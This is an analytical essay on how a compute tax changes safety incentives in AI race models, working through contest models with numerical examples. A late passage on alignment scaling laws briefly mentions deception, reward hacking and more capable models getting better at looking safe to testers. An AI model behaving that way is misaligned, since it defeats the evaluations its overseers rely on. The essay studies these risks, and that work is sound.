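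The problem is worse when each developer's cost per unit is constant. Hirshleifer shows that in the difference form, an extra unit raises either side's chance of winning by the same amount, however unequal the two sides are. Two developers with different constant unit costs therefore can't both be buying the amount that is best for them unless one buys nothing. Ewerhart and Sun (2024), in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, find that when luck plays a fair part in the outcome, at most one contestant makes any effort, however many there are. When luck plays little part, some contestants choose their effort at random.

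If constant unit costs are high enough, nobody buys anything, an outcome Hirshleifer calls peace. *Success in contests* finds the same outcome in other contests where the odds do not jump at zero effort, and notes that in that case a cost advantage brings no greater success. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, gives the exact condition for peace in the difference form. For two developers with the same constant unit cost c, the prize must be no more than 4c/k. With a unit cost of 1 and k = 0.1, the limit is 40, so developers would race for a prize of 45. A 25 per cent tax would raise the limit to 50 and stop the race. In the ratio form, no tax could stop it. Ewerhart gives the example of melting Arctic ice, which makes operations there cheaper for every state and may turn peace into conflict.

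Peace in this sense is hard to apply to AI. If neither developer has bought any compute, the formula gives each an even chance of the prize, but in reality nobody would have built the system.

The tax does not always reduce spending in the difference form. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, with k = 0.04 and a unit cost of 1, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The weaker side buys nothing, and the stronger buys 65.8 units and wins 93.3 per cent of the time. By the same formula, a 25 per cent tax would reduce the stronger side's purchase to 59.3 units and its chance of winning to 91.5 per cent, but raise its spending, including the tax, from 65.8 to 74.1.

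### When precautions become cheaper

Suppose that developers also choose a safety share, and that the chance of a safe win still depends only on that share. Raising the share by one percentage point lowers performance by 0.6 units for a developer with 60 units and by 0.48 units for a developer with 48. In the ratio form, the smaller loss makes no difference, because only the percentage loss matters and it is the same for both developers. In the difference form, the number of units lost matters, so precautions reduce a developer's chance of winning by less in the smaller race.

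If a developer has x units and a chance q of winning, raising its safety share s by a small amount d increases the chance that a win is safe by the fraction d/s, as before. In the difference form, it also reduces the chance of winning by the fraction kx(1 − q)d. Identical developers each have q = 1/2, so setting the two fractions equal gives s = 2/(kx). In the table, k = 0.1 and both developers have the same capability.

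| | Ratio form, 60 units each | Ratio form, 48 units each | Difference form, 60 units each | Difference form, 48 units each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share | 67 per cent | 67 per cent | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Capability given up for safety | 40 | 32 | 20 | 20 |
| Disaster probability | 33 per cent | 33 per cent | 67 per cent | 58 per cent |

The safety share starts lower in the difference form because of the choice of k. With k = 0.05, it would start at 67 per cent and rise to 83 per cent. For either value of k, each developer gives up a fixed quantity of capability, 2/k, so the tax raises the safety share but leaves the amount of safety work unchanged. In the ratio form, the share stays constant, so the tax reduces the amount of safety work.

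The effect can still hold when developers also choose how much compute to buy. With a prize of 1,000, costs of 0.06x² and k = 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which each developer buys 50 units and devotes 40 per cent of them to safety. A 25 per cent tax reduces each developer's purchases to 41.6 units and raises the safety share to 48 per cent. The same game also has an equilibrium in which neither developer buys anything, so the prediction depends on the developers already being in a race.

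Unequal developers also become more careful. If the leader has 60 units of compute and its rival has 50, their safety shares are 40 and 34 per cent. A 20 per cent tax leaves them with 48 and 40 units, and their safety shares rise to 48 and 44 per cent. The tax slightly reduces the leader's advantage, which alone would make it less careful, but a given safety share now takes less compute, and this has the larger effect.

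All of these gains assume that a unit of lead counts for as much in the smaller race as in the larger one. If luck instead shrank in proportion to capability, a one-fifth fall in capabilities would raise k from 0.1 to 0.125, and the identical developers in the table would go back to giving up a third.

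## When capability is assigned by chance

In the races discussed so far, developers bought their capability, or the compute behind it, and the tax affected them by raising the price. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice*, chance assigns each team's capability, and each team chooses only how careful to be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit this model with first formalising the race to the bottom. Several later models build on it.

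The model has n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and m with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. (Here c is not a unit cost, and m is the paper's μ.) A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams do not care who wins when e = 0, but consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

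Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so m measures how much teams differ in ability relative to that penalty. With two teams and m = 10, their abilities differ by more than one point about four times in five, and skimping on safety rarely changes the winner. With m = 0.1, a team can overtake any rival by skipping a tenth of the precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, which reuses the model, interprets m as how hard the technology is to develop relative to how hard it is to make fully safe.

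### What the teams know

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. A developer may know exactly what resources it has and still not know its capability, because it doesn't know how hard the problem is.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount d. Its score rises by d, which raises its chance of winning by d/m, however many teams there are. Winning in place of a rival is worth es, because the team gets s instead of (1 − e)s. The cut therefore gains the team esd/m. It also costs the team d/n, because the team might have won anyway, and its win would now be less safe. The gain equals the loss when

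s = m/(en),

or the team chooses s = 1 if the formula gives more than that.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk when that capability is low. With two teams and e = 1, each gives up half its capability for safety. If the rival does this, its score is half its capability. A team with capability c and safety s then wins if the rival's capability is below 2(c − s), which happens with probability 2(c − s)/m. The team's expected payoff is 2s(c − s)/m, which is largest at s = c/2.

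If every team knows the others' capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap g between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to lower its safety to just under s − g. Winning that way would yield about s − g, while losing yields (1 − e)s, so overtaking is worthwhile only if s is above g/e. The leader therefore chooses safety g/e, or complete safety if g/e is above 1, and wins.

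| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Disaster probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | m/(en) | 1 − m/(en) |
| Its own capability | c/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nm/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | g/e | 1 − m/(e(n + 1)) |

These formulas hold while m is low enough that no draw leads to complete safety. The upper limit on m is en with no information, en − e + 1 with private information and e with public information. Above these limits, the disaster probability is zero with no information and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)mⁿ) with private information. With public information, it is the formula in the table plus (m − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)mⁿ).

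With two teams, e = 1 and m = 1, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent if teams know no one's capability and 66.7 per cent if they know either their own or everyone's. The probability is the same in the last two cases because the better of two draws averages 2m/3, and half of that equals the average gap between two draws, m/3.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) illustrates the danger of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States responded with a rapid, risky build-up. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper's example of public information is Sputnik, whose launch showed the United States that a close rival had got ahead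 and pushed it into a space race.

### A tax with nothing to act on

In the model as written, a compute tax has no effect. Each team's capability is assigned at random and fixed, and teams don't pay for it, so no price enters their payoffs. Even adding a fee for every team wouldn't change their safety choices, because a team would owe the same amount whatever safety level it chose. This is weak support for the claim that a tax delays the race without affecting safety, because with fixed capabilities the tax doesn't delay the race either.

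Emery-Xu and colleagues also fix each state's capability, arguing that technology races are usually too short for states to increase their military budgets much. But even if a state's budget is fixed, a tax lowers its capability by reducing what the budget buys. The researchers suggest a further model in which states choose how much to spend and can stay out of the race.

We can let the tax into the model by asking what it does to the scores. Two possibilities leave every choice as it was:

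- The tax lowers all scores by the same amount, for example by delaying every team by six months. Whatever safety levels the teams choose, they finish in the same order as before.
- The tax shrinks capability and the cost of precautions by the same fraction, so a score of c − s becomes 0.8(c − s). The order is again the same.

In the second case, the highest draw falls from 1 to 0.8, but complete safety also subtracts only 0.8 points, so m, the ratio of the two, is still 1.

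### When only capability shrinks

Suppose a government will award a decisive contract on a fixed date to the developer with the most capable system. Developer A is on course for 90 points of capability and B for 40, and complete safety would require giving up 100 points. Each knows the other's position, and e = 1. A can give up 50 points for safety and still keep B from winning, so its system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe.

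A 25 per cent tax leaves them on course for 72 and 32 points, so A can now give up only 40 points. If complete safety still costs 100, the probability that A's system is safe falls to 40 per cent.

In the full model, the same tax lowers m from 1 to 0.8. With two teams and e = 1, the disaster probability rises from 50 to 60 per cent with no information, and from 66.7 to 73.3 per cent with private or public information.

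Measured by the share of its points it gives up, A is as careful after the tax as before. It gave up 50 of 90 points before the tax and 40 of 72 after it, or 56 per cent each time. With private information, each team still gives up half of what it has. The tax therefore leaves the safety share unchanged but raises the probability of disaster, because safety in this model depends on the amount given up, whereas in the simple model it depends on the share.

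A substitution shows why this happens regardless of what the teams know. Ranking teams by 0.8c − s gives the same order as ranking them by c − 1.25s. If we call 1.25s the team's sacrifice, the contest over sacrifices is the same as the contest before the tax, except that payoffs are rescaled because they are proportional to safety. Teams therefore choose the same sacrifices as before, and each sacrifice now yields a fifth less safety. The argument holds even if the draws aren't uniform, provided every team falls short of complete safety.

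Lower enmity makes the race safer, but the tax still raises the risk. With two teams and e = 0.5, the tax raises it from 55.6 to 64.4 per cent with private information and from 41.7 to 49.5 per cent with public information. With no information, teams are only just willing to be completely safe before the tax, so the tax raises the risk from zero to 20 per cent.

*Racing to the precipice* finds that a higher m always reduces the risk, but its authors thought people could do little to change m, because the technology largely determines it. If a tax reduces capability but leaves the cost of precautions the same, it lowers m, which raises the risk.

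### Measuring leads in months

The result reverses if the first developer to reach a fixed level of capability wins. Suppose that level is 100 and, when the tax begins, one developer is at 90 and another at 80. Without the tax, both advance by 10 a year and reach 100 after one and two years. If the tax slows both to 8 a year, they take 1.25 and 2.5 years, so the lead grows from one year to 1.25 years.

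Suppose complete safety takes two years of testing, with or without the tax. Before the tax, the leader could spend a year on precautions without letting its rival win, which gave its system a 50 per cent chance of being safe. After the tax, it can spend 1.25 years, which raises the chance to 62.5 per cent.

In an example of the full model, each developer starts at a random capability level between 70 and 90. If capability grows by 10 a year, their possible arrival dates span two years, which is also the time needed for complete safety, so m = 1. If growth slows to 8 a year, the dates span two and a half years and m rises to 1.25.

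| With two teams and e = 1 | m | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 1 | 50 per cent | 66.7 per cent | 66.7 per cent |
| Tax shrinks capability, precautions cost the same capability | 0.8 | 60 per cent | 73.3 per cent | 73.3 per cent |
| Tax lengthens leads, precautions take the same time | 1.25 | 37.5 per cent | 58.3 per cent | 58.7 per cent |

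In the last row, public information is slightly more dangerous than private information because some leads are now longer than complete safety requires, and the surplus adds no safety. The calculation leaves out any impatience to finish and any danger that builds up during the extra time.

### What a developer gains by skipping precautions

The same 25 per cent tax raises the risk in one calculation and lowers it in the other because the two calculations differ in what a developer gains by skipping precautions. If the gain is a fixed amount of capability and leads in capability have shrunk, a given cut in precautions lets the developer overtake more rivals. The developer overtakes fewer if the gain is a fixed amount of time and leads in time have lengthened.

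The result also depends on how the race ends, which differs between the two calculations. Suppose precautions take six months and the race ends on a fixed date. Skipping them gives a developer six more months of progress. The tax cuts the capability gained in that time by a fifth, but it also cuts rivals' leads by a fifth, so it does not affect the safety choice. The same is true if precautions use up a fixed amount of capability and the race has a finish line, because replacing that capability takes 25 per cent longer and leads, measured in time, are also 25 per cent longer.

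Some precautions tie up a fixed number of chips for the whole race. The tax leaves each developer with fewer chips, but the precaution still needs the same number, so it slows the developer by a larger fraction. In a race to a finish line, that slowdown also lasts longer.

| What precautions cost | Most capable on a fixed date wins | First to a fixed capability wins |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of compute | No change | No change |
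| A fixed amount of capability, once | More dangerous | No change |
| A fixed number of chips throughout | More dangerous | More dangerous |
| A fixed length of time | No change | Safer |

The table assumes that the tax reduces every developer's rate of progress by the same fraction. The fixed-date column also assumes that the race begins when the tax does, because a tax cannot shrink an existing lead.

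In many race models, precautions reduce speed by a proportion, which puts these models in the neutral first row. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company advances by 1 step in a round if it develops safely and by 1.5 steps if it does not, and the company that has advanced furthest wins. Slowing everyone by a fifth changes these to 0.8 and 1.2 steps, so unsafe development is still 1.5 times as fast.

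*To regulate or not* (2019) also lets developers multiply their speed by ignoring safety. If the race can end early and the risk lies between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is now the speed multiplier, developers drift into unsafe behaviour even though safety would be better for them collectively. For a multiplier of 2, the range is 50 to 83 per cent. A tax that slows safe and unsafe development equally does not change either limit.

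Some precautions seem to depend on calendar time. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models safety as rising with research time, but with diminishing returns, so an extra quarter of a year would add less safety than in the linear model here.

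The tax may also lengthen those six months of precautions. An outside expert needs about as long to examine a model whatever chips cost, but safety training and automated tests run on chips, so they would take longer at a lab with fewer chips. If the tax made all of this work take 25 per cent longer, the precautions would lengthen along with the leads, and the tax would be neutral again. Risk falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent only if none of the work slows down.

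### Luck, information and the option to pause

The 2016 journal version of *Racing to the precipice* makes its policy conclusions conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models. One unrealistic feature of its model is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the uniform draws and the payoffs but model two states in a difference-form contest, where luck also affects who wins. They call the contest's sensitivity to a lead its decisiveness. As decisiveness grows without limit, their model approaches the original.

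They prove that greater decisiveness raises the risk whenever states have no information or only private information, unless the risk is zero. One of the neutral taxes is therefore no longer neutral. Multiplying both capability and the cost of precautions by 0.8 now has the same effect as reducing decisiveness by a fifth, so it makes the race safer. Subtracting the same amount from both scores is still neutral.

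The other two taxes still change the risk in the same directions in the easiest case to calculate. With no information, e = 1, m = 1 and a decisiveness of 10, the formula gives a disaster probability of 42 per cent before the tax. The probability rises to 52 per cent if only capability shrinks, and falls to 30 per cent if leads in time lengthen while precautions take as long as before. If capability and the burden of precautions shrink together, it falls to 39.5 per cent. These effects depend on the role of luck staying constant while capability changes, as in any difference-form contest.

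A tax could also change what developers know, because a government would have to measure each developer's compute to collect it, and the figures might become public. In the original model with two teams and m = 1, moving from private to public information does not change the risk when e = 1, but lowers it from 55.6 to 41.7 per cent when e = 0.5. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can respond to each other during the race, hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slow pace, which is another reason to think disclosure could help.

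Smaller leads are not always bad for safety. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. A state pauses if catastrophe would be bad enough, and how bad depends on its position in the race. In one setting, with a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 73 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If its rival is pausing, the leader pauses too when catastrophe would be at least 0.39 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard gains more by racing, so it pauses only when catastrophe would be at least 2.79 times as bad as a safe win is good.

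A tax that shrank the lead to 0.08 and changed nothing else would raise the leader's threshold to 0.61 and lower the laggard's to 2.57. The leader would be less willing to pause, but a mutual pause would be easier to sustain because that depends on the laggard. Lengthening the lead to 0.125, which made the original race safer, would have the opposite effects, raising the laggard's threshold to 3.03 and making a mutual pause harder to sustain.

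Enmity may also reverse the effect of a longer lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a larger gap between the states lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A moderately hostile laggard holds off on deploying unless it catches up with the leader. If the model is right, a tax that lengthened the leader's advantage from 12 months to 15 could make a race between bitter enemies more dangerous, even though it gave the leader more time for testing.

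## When developers divide compute between safety and performance

Jensen and colleagues' model of compute prices allows for safety work that uses compute and gets harder as systems become more capable. In this model, a uniform tax can make the race safer or more dangerous, and it leaves safety unchanged only in a special case.

### Two uses for the same chips

Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit and uses y units for performance and z units for safety. Its performance is

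p = By^β

and its chance of winning is its share of total performance. The odds that it does not cause a disaster are

Az^α/p^θ.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β (beta) | Percentage gain in performance from 1 per cent more performance compute |
| α (alpha) | Percentage gain in the odds of safety from 1 per cent more safety compute, if performance stays the same |
| θ (theta) | Percentage fall in the odds of safety from 1 per cent more performance, if safety compute stays the same |
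| A and B | Overall productivity of safety work and of performance work |

A more capable system is harder to make safe if θ is positive, but not if θ is zero. Jensen and colleagues illustrate the positive case with letting a self-driving car use city streets as well as highways, although that is a choice about how to use a system, and their model is about how much to invest in one. θ can also be negative, for instance if the market counts a system as high-performing only when it is safe.

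The model can combine the developers' risks in two ways. In the base case, each developer might cause a disaster whether or not it wins. In the alternative, only the winner can cause one. Suppose developer A is 90 per cent safe and wins two times in three, while developer B is 60 per cent safe. If both can cause a disaster, the chance of avoiding one is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent. If only the winner can, the chance is 80 per cent.

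The winner collects a prize if no disaster occurs. If one does, nobody gets the prize and every developer incurs a disaster cost, d.

### The condition for neutrality

Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher compute price makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. This is their Claim 1, and it covers both ways of adding up risk. In their square-root illustration, α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1. (A sentence in the paper's introduction gives a condition that conflicts with this one, but the abstract, the claim and the algebra agree.)

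They checked the claim at a finite number of parameter values but did not prove it. Their program starts from a guess at each developer's purchases, replaces each guess with the best reply to the others, and repeats until the purchases stop changing. They describe such results as robust observations about the model, not strict mathematical results.

Neutrality at the threshold itself does have a short proof, using the same change of units as in the simple model. Combining the two formulas above gives the odds of safety in terms of compute alone:

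(A/B^θ) × z^α/y^(θβ).

Now let Y and Z be the money a developer spends on performance and safety, including a tax at rate t. This money buys Y/(r(1 + t)) and Z/(r(1 + t)) units, so the odds of safety become

(A/B^θ) × (r(1 + t))^(θβ − α) × Z^α/Y^(θβ).

The tax again cancels out of the chance of winning. For a given amount of spending, it multiplies the odds of safety by (1 + t)^(θβ − α), which has the same effect as a change in A, the productivity of safety work. With α = β = 0.5, a 25 per cent tax multiplies these odds by 1.12 if θ = 2, by 1 if θ = 1 and by 0.89 if θ = 0.

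When θ = α/β, the exponent is zero and the tax has no effect on the game. The odds of safety then depend only on z/y, the ratio of safety compute to performance compute, so cutting both by a fifth doesn't change the odds. This is the case in the simple model, where A, B, α, β and θ all equal 1. The odds there are z/y, and the probability of safety is z/(y + z), which is the safety share.

The proof holds even if developers differ in productivity, in the pre-tax price they pay, in how much they would lose in a disaster, and in what they believe A to be. It requires only that they all have the same β, so that the tax cancels out of the contest, and that θβ equals α for each of them.

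### How much developers undo

Away from the threshold, the direction of the effect is less obvious. If θ is 2, the tax makes each dollar of safety spending more effective, but developers might respond by spending less on safety and more on winning. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model, calls this risk compensation. The group describes a safety breakthrough that everyone adopts, but companies use it to build more capable systems, so deployed systems remain as risky as before. It also describes a case in which the breakthrough raises total risk, but considers this very unlikely in practice.

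Jensen and colleagues' model lets us calculate how much of the benefit two identical developers compete away. In this example, the prize is 100, compute costs 1 per unit before tax, α and β are 0.5, d is zero and only the winner can cause a disaster. For each value of θ, we choose A so that the probability of disaster is 20 per cent before the tax. A 25 per cent tax then has the following effects.

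| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety compute, before and after | 4 and 3.4 | 4 and 3.2 | 4 and 3.2 |
| Performance compute, before and after | 10 and 7.9 | 6 and 4.8 | 2 and 1.7 |
| Safety share, before and after | 29 and 30 per cent | 40 and 40 per cent | 67 and 65 per cent |
| Disaster probability after, if spending did not change | 21.8 per cent | 20 per cent | 18.3 per cent |
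| Disaster probability after, in equilibrium | 21.4 per cent | 20 per cent | 19.6 per cent |

With θ = 2, competition between developers erases about three-quarters of the safety gain. The race is still slightly safer, even though developers put a smaller share of their compute into safety than before. With θ = 0, they put in a larger share, but the race is more dangerous. A regulator that tracked only safety shares would therefore be wrong in both cases about whether the race had become safer.

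In the θ = 2 column, developers cut safety compute by 21 per cent and performance compute by 13 per cent. The odds of safety still rise because the less capable systems need less safety compute. Jensen and colleagues explain this safer case by saying that developers reduce performance more than safety, which is true of the odds of safety but not of compute.

In this version of the model, developers never undo the whole effect. Let h be the disaster probability. If a developer raises its safety spending by 1 per cent, the odds of safety rise by α per cent and the probability of safety rises by αh per cent. If it raises its performance spending by 1 per cent, its chance of winning rises by β/2 per cent and the probability of safety falls by θβh per cent. At the best choice, the last 1 per cent of each kind of spending just pays for itself, so for a prize V,

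Z = αh(1 − h)V/2 and Y = β(1 − h)(1 − 2θh)V/4.

Putting these amounts into the formula for the odds shows how productive safety work must be for the race to settle at a given h. The required productivity is proportional to

(1 − h)^(1 + θβ − α) × (1 − 2θh)^(θβ)/h^(1 + α).

If θ ≥ 0 and α < 1, this expression always falls as h rises. More productive safety work therefore goes with a lower equilibrium risk, and Claim 1 follows for two identical developers when only the winner can cause a disaster. When both can, the first exponent becomes 1 + 2(θβ − α), and the same argument works if α ≤ θβ + 0.5. This condition covers the square-root illustration for any θ ≥ 0. Outside that range, the evidence for the claim is still numerical.

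### Does safety need more compute as systems improve?

To keep the same odds of safety, a developer that increases its performance compute by 1 per cent needs θβ/α per cent more safety compute. The condition θ > α/β means that this ratio is above 1, so safety takes up a growing share of compute as systems improve. A higher price makes the race safer in that case, but more dangerous if the ratio is below 1. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the paper, explains the result in much the same way.

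The ratio also avoids a measurement problem. The value of θ depends on the scale for performance, because a 1 per cent rise in a test score may be a small advance on one test and a large one on another. Changing the scale moves θ and β in opposite directions, so θβ stays the same. Researchers can therefore find out which side of the threshold an industry is on by comparing two amounts of compute, without an agreed measure of capability.

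The effect of cheaper compute on safety depends on whether safety compute grows faster or more slowly than performance compute. This threshold differs slightly from the common claim that safety must keep up with capability. If a small gain on a performance test takes a large amount of compute, safety compute could grow faster than test performance but more slowly than performance compute. Safety would then take a shrinking share of the total, and cheaper compute would make the race safer.

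Jensen and colleagues (2023) had little evidence about this. They cite language model studies from 2021 and 2022 in which safety results on some benchmarks followed power laws. In one of these studies, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved similarly as parameter count grew. Jensen and colleagues mention this as a reason to think that cheaper compute might increase safety. It is weak evidence about the ratio because it does not measure how much more safety work a larger model needs to reach the same level of risk.

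*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) sets out to measure nearly the right quantity, the "alignment burden", which it defines as the effort a given method needs to hold a fixed safety target as models become more capable. It treats each kind of risk separately, including jailbreaks, deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Its preregistered case study used data on adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The models were text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of robustness grew as the 0.60 power of scale (95 per cent interval 0.42 to 0.78), so ten times the scale needed about four times the defence compute. The compute used to train the underlying models grew faster.

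For that risk and method, the ratio is below 1, so a compute tax would make the race slightly more dangerous in Jensen and colleagues' model. With a ratio of 0.6 and α = 0.5, a 25 per cent tax would lower the chance of safety from 80 per cent to 79.3 per cent if spending did not change.

A classifier only sorts text into categories, and resisting manipulated inputs is a much narrower goal than making a powerful AI agent pursue what its developers intend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* leaves open which case applies to frontier assistants. It also distinguishes between the alignment observed in tests, the alignment found in audits, and a model's true alignment. If more capable models are better at looking safe, the effort needed to get them through a test could grow slowly while the effort needed to make them safe grew quickly. An estimate based on tests would then place the industry on the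 wrong side of the threshold.

A tax could also raise some risks and lower others. Suppose a developer has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each of two independent risks, with ratios of 0.6 and 1.5, and α is 0.5 for both. After a 25 per cent tax, with spending unchanged, the chances become 89.6 and 90.5 per cent. The overall chance of safety rises only from 81.0 to 81.1 per cent, so the tax looks neutral even though neither risk meets the condition for neutrality.

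The evidence does not establish the direction of the effect for frontier systems. The one recent measurement supports cheap compute. The argument for expensive compute is that very capable systems may bring new problems, such as deceiving their testers, which may take a much larger share of a developer's resources to solve. A single power law cannot represent such a change. If the ratio rose from below 1 to above 1 as systems improved, the same tax would be harmful early in the race and helpful later.

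### Different prices for different developers

Jensen and colleagues also consider a government that can charge each developer a different price for compute. If developers lose more than the prize in a disaster, the government can bring the probability of disaster as close to zero as it likes by making compute cheap enough for just one of them. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that its rivals pose little threat, and it can spend its cheap compute on safety. A modest discount may instead make disaster more likely, because the favoured developer uses it to compete harder.

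In another case, one developer's performance work is twice as productive as its rival's, and a government can halve the price of compute for either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is safer than helping the weaker one whenever θ is above −1. When θ is high, helping neither is safest. These results fit the earlier finding that an equal per-unit tax makes the race slightly more dangerous in the simple model, since that tax works like a uniform percentage tax combined with a discount for the weaker developer.

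Jensen and colleagues find that when only the winner can cause a disaster, a discount for the more safety-conscious developer helps if its rival believes that safety is trivially easy. When the two differ only moderately, the discount can make the race more dangerous than the same discount for the rival would. The rival responds to a disadvantage by cutting more corners than the cautious developer would in its place.

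In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising for improving safety. Jensen thinks it is probably much better to make the price depend on what a developer does, for example by giving a discount to those that pass a safety audit.

### When resources are fixed

Developers in this model can buy as much compute as they want at the going price. In the short run, a developer may instead have a fixed budget or a fixed supply of chips. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms in this position, which divide fixed resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fudenberg and Koh point out that these firms make their choices only once, so they cannot respond to each other as the race unfolds.

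A firm's expected value from achieving AGI changes sign at the same critical number of firms as the effect of extra resources on risk. It is positive below that number and negative above it, but firms race even when it is negative. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, Dziuda explains that they do so because others are racing and a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

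Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because the firms spend some of them on safety, but make it more dangerous when there are many firms. In this model, a uniform tax on firms with fixed budgets therefore raises the risk when there are few firms and lowers it when there are many.

An invented example shows how the number of firms can reverse the effect. Each developer has the same resources and would take 10 years on average to build AGI if it put them all into speed. The probability that the winner's system is safe equals the share of its resources that the winner puts into safety. The winner gains 100 if its system is safe, every developer loses 50 if there is a disaster, and developers discount the future at 10 per cent a year. The table shows what happens if each developer loses half its resources.

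| | 2 developers | 4 developers | 8 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of AGI to each developer when it arrives | 19 | 0 | −10 |
| Expected years to AGI, before and after | 16 and 31 | 7.5 and 15 | 3.5 and 7 |
| Disaster probability, before and after | 30.9 and 31.9 per cent | 33.3 and 33.3 per cent | 35.8 and 35.2 per cent |

A developer choosing its speed compares winning now with letting the race continue. With two developers, the race will probably end well for both, so staying in it has a present value of 7.3. Halving resources delays the good outcome and lowers this value to 4.4. Winning now becomes more attractive by comparison, so developers cut safety to improve their chances. With eight developers, the race will probably end badly for each of them, so staying in it has a present value of −7.3. Halving resources delays the bad outcome and raises this value to −5.5, which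 gives developers less reason to try to win first. The two effects balance at four developers.

The changes are small even though the cut is drastic. A 25 per cent tax would change each of these disaster probabilities by less than half a percentage point. The number of developers matters more, since going from two to eight raises the risk by about five percentage points before any tax.

It is hard to tell which side of the critical number the AI industry is on. UChicago Harris suggests that the model helps explain why some company leaders warn of catastrophe while continuing to develop AI. But such warnings do not show that firms expect AGI to leave them worse off on average, since a firm can fear a catastrophe and still expect to gain on average. Support for regulation does not show this either, because firms on both sides of the critical number may welcome a rule that stops their rivals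 from sacrificing safety.

Dziuda concludes that, for policy, "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources", and suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and capability. According to UChicago Harris, the paper also finds that a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed has merit, and that a firm that can credibly commit to moving more slowly can induce its rivals to slow down too.

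In the invented example, the reversal comes entirely from discounting. If the developers did not mind how long they waited, halving their resources would not change their safety shares, whether there were two developers or eight.

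## What changes when the race runs on calendar time

Discounting made the difference in that example because developers discount by the calendar, and a compute tax slows developers without slowing the calendar.

Suppose a tax slows every developer to 80 per cent of its former speed, so that work that used to take a month now takes 1.25 months. If we count time in months of work instead of calendar months, developers advance as fast as they did before the tax. But anything the tax hasn't slowed now runs 1.25 times as fast. A developer that discounts the future at 1 per cent per calendar month discounts it at 1.25 per cent per month of work. A hazard of 2 per cent per calendar month becomes 2.5 per cent per month of work, and safety research that the tax doesn't affect advances 25 per cent further in that time.

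When a tax slows every developer, they therefore play the same game at a slower pace only if discount rates, hazards and safety progress slow by the same factor. If all three stay at their old pace, the tax has the same effect on developers' choices as raising them by 25 per cent in the original race.

A compute tax doesn't change most of these. Discount rates reflect interest rates and impatience, which don't depend on the price of chips. The tax does affect some hazards. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates state hazard, the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model. Step hazard builds up per unit of capability gained, so it builds up more slowly when the tax slows developers, while state hazard continues at the same monthly rate.

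Safety progress also depends only partly on compute. Experiments on taxed chips slow down, but a higher chip price doesn't delay legislation, and *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) points out that economic policies and legal rules take time to put in place too. Conversely, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that sudden jumps in capability would leave less time for technical and social safeguards.

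### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's model contains all three kinds of calendar time. Two firms each choose a speed between zero and a maximum, and can change it at any time. The safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than the maximum speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall as its rival's grows.

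The only precaution a firm can take in this model is to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two patterns, racing and pacing. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at top speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are both at the threshold advance only as fast as it rises, so they run no risk. If one firm is ahead in this pattern, the other races to catch up, and the leader may pause to let it. Racing, pacing or both can be an equilibrium, depending on the hazard.

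A tax can be modeled as a lower top speed, assuming the compute a firm can afford limits its speed. It cannot be modeled as a higher price because development has no direct cost in the model.

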